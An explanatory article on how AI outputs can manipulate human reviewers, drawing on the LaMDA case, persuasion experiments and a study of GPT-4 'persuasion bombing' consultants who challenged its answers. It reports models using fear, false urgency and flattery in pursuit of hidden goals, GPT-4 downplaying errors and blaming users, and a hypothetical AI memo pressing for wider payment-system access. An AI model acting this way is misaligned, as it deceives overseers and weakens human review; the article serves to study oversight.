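# Human review of AI outputs that may manipulate the reviewer

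## How reading an AI output can compromise the person who checks it

In human review of AI outputs, a person reads what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may approve an answer, reject it, label it for training, or act on it. Companies use reviewers as a safeguard against mistakes and against systems that behave badly. But reviewers have to read the output, and reading it can alter their verdict, their wider beliefs or their health. This problem predates AI, and much of the evidence comes from the work of content moderators, fingerprint examiners and bank staff, who all face some version of it.

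In the best-known case involving an AI system, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced in 2022 that the chatbot he had been testing was sentient.

### Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organization. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), the company's unreleased system for building chatbots. Tiku (2022) reported in the Washington Post story *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that his task was to see whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful speech. Lemoine later told Futurism that he had many conversations with LaMDA, noted anything problematic, and passed it to the team that built the model so they could retrain it.

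Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, tested LaMDA for bias on several subjects, including religion. He said in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) that he kept asking about religion out of personal interest, and that one day LaMDA's reply was that it had a soul. On 28 March 2022 he held four conversations with it about sentience, and a colleague held five more two days later. In April he sent executives a memo compiled from these conversations. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim and dismissed it.

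Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, which he announced in a post of 6 June that KTVZ's *No, Google’s AI is not sentient* cites. Before he lost access to his account he wrote to a 200-person mailing list that LaMDA was sentient. Nobody answered. The Post ran its story on 11 June, and Google fired him on 22 July, as Kantrowitz (2022), in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*, reported the same day. (Some accounts have the leave following the press coverage. Tiku's story already mentions it, so it came first.)

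The transcript that most people read is a poor record of what convinced Lemoine. In a note on method in the internal memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient*, he explains that he and his collaborator merged nine conversations into one, cut them for length, and in places changed the order of the exchanges. They reworded some of their own prompts and marked those as edited. They kept LaMDA's wording, but where they had typed "continue" or "go on", they sometimes joined the successive replies into a single answer. The memo linked to the full logs so that colleagues could check. Lemoine opens the public version, *Is LaMDA Sentient* (2022), with a shorter note stating that they edited their prompts but never LaMDA's responses. This is accurate about LaMDA's wording but a little generous, since they had joined some of the replies.

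Lemoine's prompts to LaMDA matter more than how the separate chats were joined into one transcript. Near the start, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if that is true. WashU's *Google's 'Sentient' Chatbot Is Our Self-Deceiving Future* calls this a leading question. It is also one of the edited prompts, so a reader of the memo alone cannot tell what he originally typed. Later he says he wants to convince more engineers that LaMDA is a person, so by then he was gathering evidence for one side.

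When Tiku tried the system herself, LaMDA's answer at first was that it did not think of itself as a person. Lemoine said she had never treated it like one, so it had given her the robot she wanted. Once she followed his advice on phrasing, the dialogue became fluent. The simplest explanation is that LaMDA's text matched whatever expectation was in the prompt. Lemoine, however, took even a flat denial of personhood as consistent with his theory that LaMDA was a person.

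Lemoine told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest (he is an ordained Christian mystic) and had then tried to design experiments to prove it. He singled out an exchange about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence unless a human order or human safety requires otherwise. Lemoine thought the law described slaves. LaMDA replied by asking how a butler differs from a slave. He answered that a butler is paid, and LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. He took this for self-awareness about its own needs. According to Theos (2022), he also argued that personal and religious beliefs are bound to come in because science has no accepted definition of sentience. In a 2023 essay quoted by Futurism, he argued that LaMDA behaved anxiously as well as describing anxiety, because under enough pressure it broke its own restrictions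 on religious advice.

Google called Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient "wholly unfounded" in its final statement, printed in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. The company said that LaMDA had gone through 11 reviews and that it had dismissed Lemoine for persistently breaching its employment and data security policies. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that almost all outside experts disagreed with him. Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. This is the closest the case comes to showing how often people form that belief, but it counts only those who spoke up. Agüera y Arcas, who had rejected the claim, wrote in the Economist that he had felt the ground shift under his feet during his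 own conversations with LaMDA.

### Three kinds of damage

The most obvious harm is that the reviewer misjudges the output. Lemoine was assigned to check a chatbot for bias, and his judgement on that question seems to have remained sound. Prater (2022) found that he was still keen to tell people about the chatbot's prejudices after he was fired.

Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, which nobody had asked him to assess, and he still believed it when Futurism interviewed him in 2023. A reviewer carries a belief like this into every later review of the same system's outputs. In the transcript, Lemoine promises LaMDA that he will do everything he can to make others treat it well, which is an awkward promise for a tester whose findings lead to retraining. There is no evidence that the promise softened his reports, but an employer would have had reason to ask whether it did.

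Psychological injury is a separate problem, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Lemoine suffered it. Most of what researchers know about it comes from content moderators, who read or watch disturbing material for a living and can keep giving accurate verdicts for months while becoming ill.

A reviewer is compromised when what they read has harmed their judgement, wider beliefs or health, so that others can no longer rely on their verdicts as before. A single error does not necessarily make a reviewer compromised. Someone who misreads a figure late in the day can review just as well the next morning. A colleague can also overturn a wrong verdict before anyone acts on it, but doing so does not undo a change in the reviewer's beliefs or an injury to their health.

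### A reviewer who can give reasons

Lemoine could explain his reasons, which makes it harder to claim that LaMDA's text had damaged his judgement. If a reviewer changes their mind after reading an output and can say why, it is unclear whether anything has gone wrong.

One view is that being persuaded by an output does not compromise a reviewer. Review exists so that an output's content can affect the verdict, which it can't do if no argument could change the reviewer's mind. Colleagues can test the reviewer's reasons once they are stated, and a reviewer who disagrees with them may later prove right. *Блейка Лемуан попереджав людство, що ШІ може бути свідомим* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the Cambridge professor Lucius Caviola, who recalls that everyone thought Lemoine was crazy and says that several researchers inside Google now work on AI consciousness. Neuroscientists remain mostly sceptical about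 current models, and AI companies disagree in public. *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society* (Yildirim, 2026) reports the Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman's charge that Anthropic trains its model Claude to believe it is conscious. This doesn't show that Lemoine was right about LaMDA, but it does mean that the apparent absurdity of his belief is a weak reason to call him compromised.

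Being able to state reasons is too easy a test of whether an AI output has manipulated a reviewer, because people find reasons for beliefs they reached in other ways. Lemoine said outright that his conviction came first and his experiments afterwards. Much of his evidence also came from the system he was testing. In the transcript, he rightly raises the possibility that he is projecting, but then asks LaMDA how he could tell. When he mentions that it often describes things it cannot have done, such as being in a classroom, LaMDA replies that it is trying to empathize, and he moves on after one follow-up question.

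In a parallel case, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays in May 2026 arguing that Claude is conscious. Dawkins follows the philosophical literature on the subject and could explain his reasoning. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* points out that his conclusion came after hours of conversation, a leading question, and what Gleick supposes was a flattering response from Claude to the draft of Dawkins's novel. The reasons a person gives for a belief can differ from what led them to it, even when they are being honest.

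The second answer is the safer basis for designing a review. A more demanding test is whether a reviewer's reasons convince someone who has not had the same exposure to the system's outputs, using evidence that the system did not supply. Lemoine's reasons did badly on this test. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, read a shortened version of his memo and saw a computer program. But a lone reviewer who is right will also fail this test, and Google had a stake in the outcome.

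### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

This section uses simplified definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, with or without good reasons. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound argument and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a known bias. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs. A writer can also manipulate readers without saying anything false, for example by frightening them with true statements.

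*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) surveys experiments in which chatbots measurably shifted opinions. It uses "persuasion" narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. The broad sense, which covers both, suits review better because a reviewer often cannot tell while reading which of the two is happening. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

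El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative output by its likely effect on the reader's decision-making, whereas many philosophers define manipulation as intentional. A reviewer can therefore apply their definition without settling whether a language model intends anything. They also warn that rational persuasion can cause harm when the listener lacks a relevant fact. For example, good arguments may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when they don't know the child is allergic to it. An AI system can cause the same kind of harm by choosing which true facts to show a reviewer.

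### The payment memo

Suppose an AI system at a company submits a 600-word memo requesting wider access to the company's payment system, and one person must approve or refuse the request.

The memo could be merely wrong. A counting error might put last year's late payments at 40 when there were 60. The reviewer can catch that by looking at the accounts, and the error doesn't discourage them from looking. A manipulative memo interferes with the checking itself. It might falsely state that the finance director has already agreed (deception), or it might contain only true sentences but stress a real deadline so heavily that the reviewer skips the accounts.

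Automation bias is a reader's habit of trusting a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Psychologists usually divide the resulting errors into following a machine's bad advice and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A reviewer with this habit might approve a mistaken memo even if it was honest and too clumsy to persuade anyone on its merits. Rewording the memo would not help much, but making the reviewer consult the relevant accounts before reading it might.

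Reading the memo is also a milder exposure than Lemoine's. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that persuasion by generative AI is a new kind of risk because the system can adjust to each reply, it can move a person over a long exchange by steps too small to notice, and no human reviews the vast number of conversations between users and AI systems. A reviewer who reads a 600-word memo once and cannot reply avoids the first two risks, and a colleague can easily read the same memo. If the company lets the reviewer question the system, both risks return, and somebody would have to read the log of that conversation too.

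### The stages of a review

Most review arrangements consist of some or all of the same five stages.

1. Filter. An automatic check decides which outputs reach a person, and which person.
2. Presentation. The reviewer sees the output whole, in part, or after a rewriting layer, a step that hides, summarises or rewords some of it.
3. Judgement. The reviewer approves, rejects or labels the output.
4. Second judgement. Another person decides as well. In a blind second review they do so without knowing the first reviewer's verdict or reasons.
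5. Action. Someone carries out what the verdict permits, either at once or after a holding period, which is a fixed wait between the decision and the action.

Google's testing of LaMDA looks inadequate against this list. Lemoine typed into a chat window and read whatever the system replied, for as long as he liked. The second judgement was far from blind, because the executives received a selection of exchanges edited by a reviewer who was already convinced, under a title that announced the question he wanted them to consider. They disagreed with him, but a reviewer's report can pass a system's persuasion on to people who never used the system, and less sceptical executives might have come to share his belief after reading the memo. His actions involving the lawyer and the congressional contact were outside any procedure Google had.

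The basic conflict in this kind of review is that showing reviewers less makes them safer but gives them less to judge by. Cutting the payment memo to one line that names the access requested would remove nearly everything that could manipulate the reviewer, but also nearly everything there is to assess. The reviewer will then end up refusing everything or approving out of habit. The usual measure of failure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong or harmful outputs that reviewers approve. A reviewer who refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero, but is no use to the company.

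The conflict is sharper when the informative parts of an output are also the persuasive ones. Lemoine could not have tested LaMDA for religious bias without asking it about religion, so some exposure was unavoidable. But by his own account, the talk of souls began in follow-up conversations that he held for himself, and limiting those might have hardly affected the bias test. The payment memo is harder to divide. The reviewer can be given its figures as a table, and its remarks about deadlines can probably be removed. But the reviewer most needs to examine its explanation of why the system needs the access, which is also the passage most likely to persuade them.

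## How well current AI systems persuade people

Lemoine's case shows that an AI system's output can change a tester's beliefs, but not how large such changes usually are. Researchers have since measured them in experiments, mostly by paying members of the public to chat with an AI and asking for their opinions before and after. None of these experiments used trained reviewers, so the results may not apply to them.

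### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with the most persuasive people they could recruit. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

The first three experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between the two groups' final ratings. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to persuade by providing information.

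The human persuaders came from several backgrounds:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best crowd workers from a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. The other rows use an average across experiments. Measured the first way, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.)

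Every group of human persuaders except the random crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament started with 1,154 crowd workers, and about the top tenth went through. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

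The researchers coached returning debaters in two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Debaters could read the AI's instructions, practise against it, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their average gain of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the best single debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

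Some of the rules favoured the AI. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a colleague or family doctor might have done better.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had already raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The sums were tiny, but participants had to give up money, which makes their choice more like approving a request than rating an opinion on a scale.

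### A slower and shorter AI

The AI had an obvious advantage over the debaters, who wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds over it. The AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version that they held to the debaters' pace. It took about 92 seconds to reply, and its messages averaged 55 words. (Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day to steer the average towards the debaters'.)

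This version tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points.

This to some extent supports giving reviewers short outputs, but the restrictions removed only roughly 30% of the AI's effect. The restricted AI still matched coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points.

The experiment also changed speed and length together, so we can't tell from it what a word limit alone would achieve. A delay between messages makes no difference to a reviewer who receives a finished document. The word limit was severe. A typical conversation had about six turns, and six messages of 55 words total 330 words, compared with 600 in the payment memo.

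*Just the Facts* (2026) offers some evidence on the effect of length alone. In the study, an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, and one version was told to be as brief as it could while still persuading. That version's replies were about half as long, and it kept at least half of the persuasive effect. A company that halves the length of its memos should probably expect a similar, partial reduction in how persuasive they are.

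The AI seems to persuade less when it has to be brief because it has room for fewer claims. In the restricted version, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they learned from it each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, and groups that made more claims also wrote more words, but claims had the stronger link with persuasion when the researchers included both in one statistical model.

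A word limit therefore removes claims that might have helped a reviewer reach a verdict, but it makes the remaining ones practical to check. If looking up a claim takes two minutes, a reviewer with half an hour could check all 12 claims in the short version but would have to take most of the 37 in the long version on trust.

### More facts and less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study published in *Science*, had already linked claims to persuasion. The researchers had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and randomly varied the models' instructions. Some instructions told the model to tell stories, some to appeal to the listener's moral values, and some to supply facts and evidence. The control instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible.

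The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction, an increase of 27%. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Training a model specifically to persuade could increase its effect by as much as 51%. Tailoring the arguments to what the model knew about the listener added less than half a point, which is some reason to worry less about a system that has learned its reviewers' habits.

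The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes a trade-off in which chatbot arguments containing more information tended to be less accurate. This may be because a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of sound evidence.

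People don't seem to notice when a persuader makes false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and just as closely linked to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

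In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found that arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those who heard the case against. However, arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the very large changes in belief.

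A reviewer's impression that an output is honest and informative is therefore poor evidence that it is either. The same experiments suggest that it would be better to screen out false claims. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. A company can't rely on an untrustworthy system to follow that instruction, but it can have another person or program verify the claims before the reviewer reads them.

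### Manipulative cues and changed minds

The experiments described so far measured persuasion in the broad sense, and an AI that persuades by presenting many facts may not be manipulating anyone. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to study manipulation separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

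The team built on the definitions by El-Sayed and colleagues and chose eight manipulative cues to look for, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The team instructed one version of the model to use such cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. A second version had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its prompt included instructions not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

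Another AI model then searched the public policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of responses from the version not told to. A model with something to gain may therefore use these techniques unprompted, which matters for review.

The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much the AI persuaded people. On public policy, both versions were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but the manipulative version did not differ significantly from the other. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake a small bonus. In health, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version did.

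The results for individual cues were also odd. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people or raised doubts about the listener's surroundings. These are loose correlations from an exploratory analysis. The model might, for instance, have appealed to guilt when a listener was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked.

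A filter that scores outputs by counting manipulative phrases would therefore be a weak defence. It could reasonably block a memo that threatens or flatters the reviewer, since an honest memo needs neither. But it would pass a memo that makes 40 calm factual claims, several of them false, and that memo may well be more persuasive.

The AI's advantage over the cards also varied by subject. It was largest in finance, where people divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and smallest in health. Part of this difference may come from the cards, which in the health studies contained supposed reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. A company that has tested its reviewers on political arguments has learned little about how they would handle payment requests.

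### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

People in these experiments had agreed to hear an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) examined AI persuasion of people who had not. The experiment randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation.

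Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary within a group). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

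The number may be small because participants rarely saw the arguments. The stealth version argued only when someone raised an economic policy, and people might seldom do that with a chatbot. So the experiment doesn't show that covert arguments fail to persuade people who read them.

Evidence from politics fits Kalla's conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. He cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, where only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Simon likewise argues that getting people's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

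Reviewers, however, are paid to read a memo to the end, while voters can ignore a text message. In this respect, review is much more like Kalla's single open conversation than the eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The stealth result is more relevant to someone who checks hundreds of outputs on unrelated subjects, a few of which happen to share a slant. It is mildly reassuring for that person, although eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use involves less reading than a full-time reviewing job.

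### Arguing back

Reviewers also know that they are reading an AI's work. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports experiments he ran with a co-author on the effect of this knowledge. Participants were easier to persuade when they were told that their partner was an AI, contrary to what most people would expect. They discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote every reply and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial view.

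People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people want to win over a person who disagrees with them and rehearse their own side of the case as they try, but see no point in trying with an AI because they think its position is fixed.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people in the debating experiments what they were talking to, so if Tomaino is right, the AI might have done even better with people who knew it was an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also suspect that the AI's long, instant replies gave people less chance to think of objections than a human debater's short, slow ones.

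A reviewer reading a finished memo has even less reason to argue, since there is nobody to reply to, but finding objections is part of the job. A company could require reviewers to write down their strongest objection before approving anything. This precaution seems easy to adopt, though none of these experiments tested it.

### What carries over to a reviewer

The part of the 2025 *Science* paper that comes closest to someone reading the payment memo is a test of single messages. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read one 200-word persuasive message from an AI, with no chance to reply. The message moved them by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved people about 3 points further, so a single message had around two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

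That figure of 6 or 7 points is a reasonable starting guess for a reviewer who reads a persuasive memo and checks nothing. It could be too low, because the models were older and the message was a third of the memo's length. People also have opinions about politics before an experiment, while a reviewer may have no prior view on whether a particular program needs access to a payment system, and so may be easier to persuade.

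There are better reasons to think it is too high. Participants had little reason to check what they read, and some had no way to. In the public policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the rules barred people from leaving the browser window, because a search would have revealed that the charities were fictitious. A reviewer can check the memo's figures against the accounts and catch a wrong one, however well the memo is written. But the accounts can't show whether the system needs wider access, and on that question the reviewer is in much the same position as someone weighing a policy proposal.

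Knowledge of the subject may help people resist AI persuasion a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far the better-informed people moved in total. The next section covers more direct evidence from professionals checking a chatbot's answers.

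Reviewers also expect mistakes, but it is unclear whether that protects them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a conversation with a persuasive AI gave some protection. But *Just the Facts* detected no weakening of the AI's effect when people were told beforehand that it would try to change their minds. A reviewer who has read thousands of harmless outputs may be no more alert than someone who has just been warned, and quite possibly less.

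In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade. Most outputs that reach a reviewer come from systems with no such instruction, so the figures are probably too high for them. The figures are better suited to the case that review is meant to guard against, in which a system has a goal that the reviewer could block. Most of the effect wears off within months, but that offers little protection because an approval can take effect within minutes.

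The damage from a 7-point shift depends on how close reviewers already are to approving. Suppose they score 100 flawed memos from 0 to 100 and approve any that score above 50. If the scores are spread evenly between 20 and 60, they approve 25 of the memos, a false approval rate of 25%. If persuasive writing adds 7 points to every score, the rate rises to about 43%. But if the scores were spread between 0 and 40, the same 7 points would not change any verdicts.

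## Consultants who questioned GPT-4 about its own answers

A reviewer who doubts an AI system's answer can ask the system to justify it, which takes seconds and feels like checking. The persuasion experiments did not test this approach, because the researchers had told the models which side to argue. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Warwick examined what happened when professionals questioned a model about its own answer.

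### The brand recommendation

The consultants worked for Boston Consulting Group. They were asked to recommend which of a fictional company's three clothing brands deserved investment, using invented interview notes and business data. As Walsh explains in *3 ways to use AI*, each wrote a memo to the company's chief executive, and the researchers scored it for correctness and persuasiveness. The consultants could use a tool built on GPT-4 however they wished, and it recorded every exchange.

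Some of them tried to validate GPT-4's suggestions by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies or simply disagreeing. GPT-4 kept to its recommendation. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes three stages by which its replies escalated:

1. At the first challenge, GPT-4 repeated its recommendation with a flood of supporting statistics.
2. If the consultant pressed on, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency.
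3. If the consultant still objected, the replies mixed claims of credibility, further logical argument and attempts to build rapport.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and group the tactics under Aristotle's ethos, logos and pathos (appeals to credibility, logic and emotion). Ethos includes replies that played down an error or blamed the user for it, as when GPT-4 told a consultant that they did not seem to have provided any financial data. Logos includes comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original conclusion. Pathos includes agreeing with the user and often writing "we".

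Published accounts disagree about the size of the study. Walsh gives 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Most likely, 244 people did the task with GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its answers. Walsh also reports 4,339 logged prompts, which would be about 60 each if they all came from the 72. But in Fortune (2026), the researchers count nearly 5,000 interactions for all 244, which would leave fewer than 700 for the other 172 people. So the 4,339 prompts probably include many from consultants who never challenged GPT-4. The training company Skills4Good AI reports 132 validation attempts, fewer than two per person. If that is right, there is much less evidence on how GPT-4 handled challenges than the number of prompts suggests.

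### Tactics and decisions

The study's main evidence is about GPT-4's replies, and the published accounts do not report how many consultants changed their recommendation because of them. The summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* mentions only that floods of unrequested data "could" lead users to override their own judgement. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went further, telling Walsh that the whole practice of keeping a human in the loop is compromised. A classification of the model's tactics cannot establish that.

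The wider experiment did measure decisions. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave consultants a task of this kind because they expected GPT-4 to handle it badly. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. GPT-4 did mislead people, but not necessarily by arguing with them. Of the 244 consultants, 27% handed nearly the whole task to GPT-4. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of that group accepted its output without changing a word. Automation bias could explain much of the drop in correct answers.

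The most accurate consultants were the 14% who did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 only narrow questions. One of them asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. This gives some support to having reviewers check things outside the chat. However, the consultants chose how to work, and the best analysts may simply have preferred this approach.

Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 is an old model, that the study's rhetorical categories are dated, and that a business student would also defend their approach when challenged. He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did score the recommendations against a fixed solution, and their two sets of graders agreed in over 95% of cases. This agreement shows that graders could tell whether a memo matched the solution, but not that the solution named the only defensible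 brand.

Downes has a good point about the defence. A consultant who asks for a justification and receives figures has got what they asked for, yet the researchers' scheme counts that reply as an appeal to logic. Much of what GPT-4 wrote was therefore ordinary persuasion. A better candidate for manipulation is a reply that apologizes for an error and then presents the same conclusion as if the error made no difference.

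Whether GPT-4 would have replied differently if its original answer had been right is a more useful question for a reviewer than whether it was manipulating anyone. If GPT-4 defends right and wrong answers in the same way, its defence does not help a reviewer tell them apart. The published accounts do not compare its replies in the two cases, so the study gives reviewers reason to be suspicious but does not show how misleading the replies were.

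### Models that give way

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the consultant study with a model from 2025 or 2026. Some newer research points to the opposite problem. University of Arizona News' *Study*, from September 2026, reports from tests of seven models that generative AI gives way to misinformed pressure and argument, and that such weaknesses may not show up in a single exchange. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) challenges models over several turns with both correct and misleading objections, since a good model should yield only to the correct ones. The consultant study would have benefited from this design.

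A model that gives in to pressure is no easier to check by questioning than one that defends its answers. If it eventually agrees with anyone who insists, its agreement mostly reflects how long the reviewer insisted. A reviewer may also not know which tendency a system has, and the same system could defend its answers on one subject and give in on another.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

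Earlier evidence on questioning was more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. They suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found a less flattering explanation for the improvement.

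On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had typed an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they typed nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answer to the rest.

A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without assessing any arguments. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows them. Answering 30 and copying 70 gives 30 + 49 = 79 correct answers, compared with 70 for the model alone. The person has caught none of the model's errors on the 70 questions they couldn't answer. The advantage disappears once the model also answers the other 30 correctly.

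People probably ask more about questions they find difficult, which weakens the link between long conversations and wrong answers as evidence that the conversations caused the errors. The link also did not appear on a reading test in which participants answered questions about long stories they did not have time to finish.

### Arguments for both answers

The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which participants' own knowledge would be of little use. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

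Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by GPT-4, one for each possible answer. This was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants' first guesses | 55% |
| After questioning GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and questioning GPT-3.5 | 73% |
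| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

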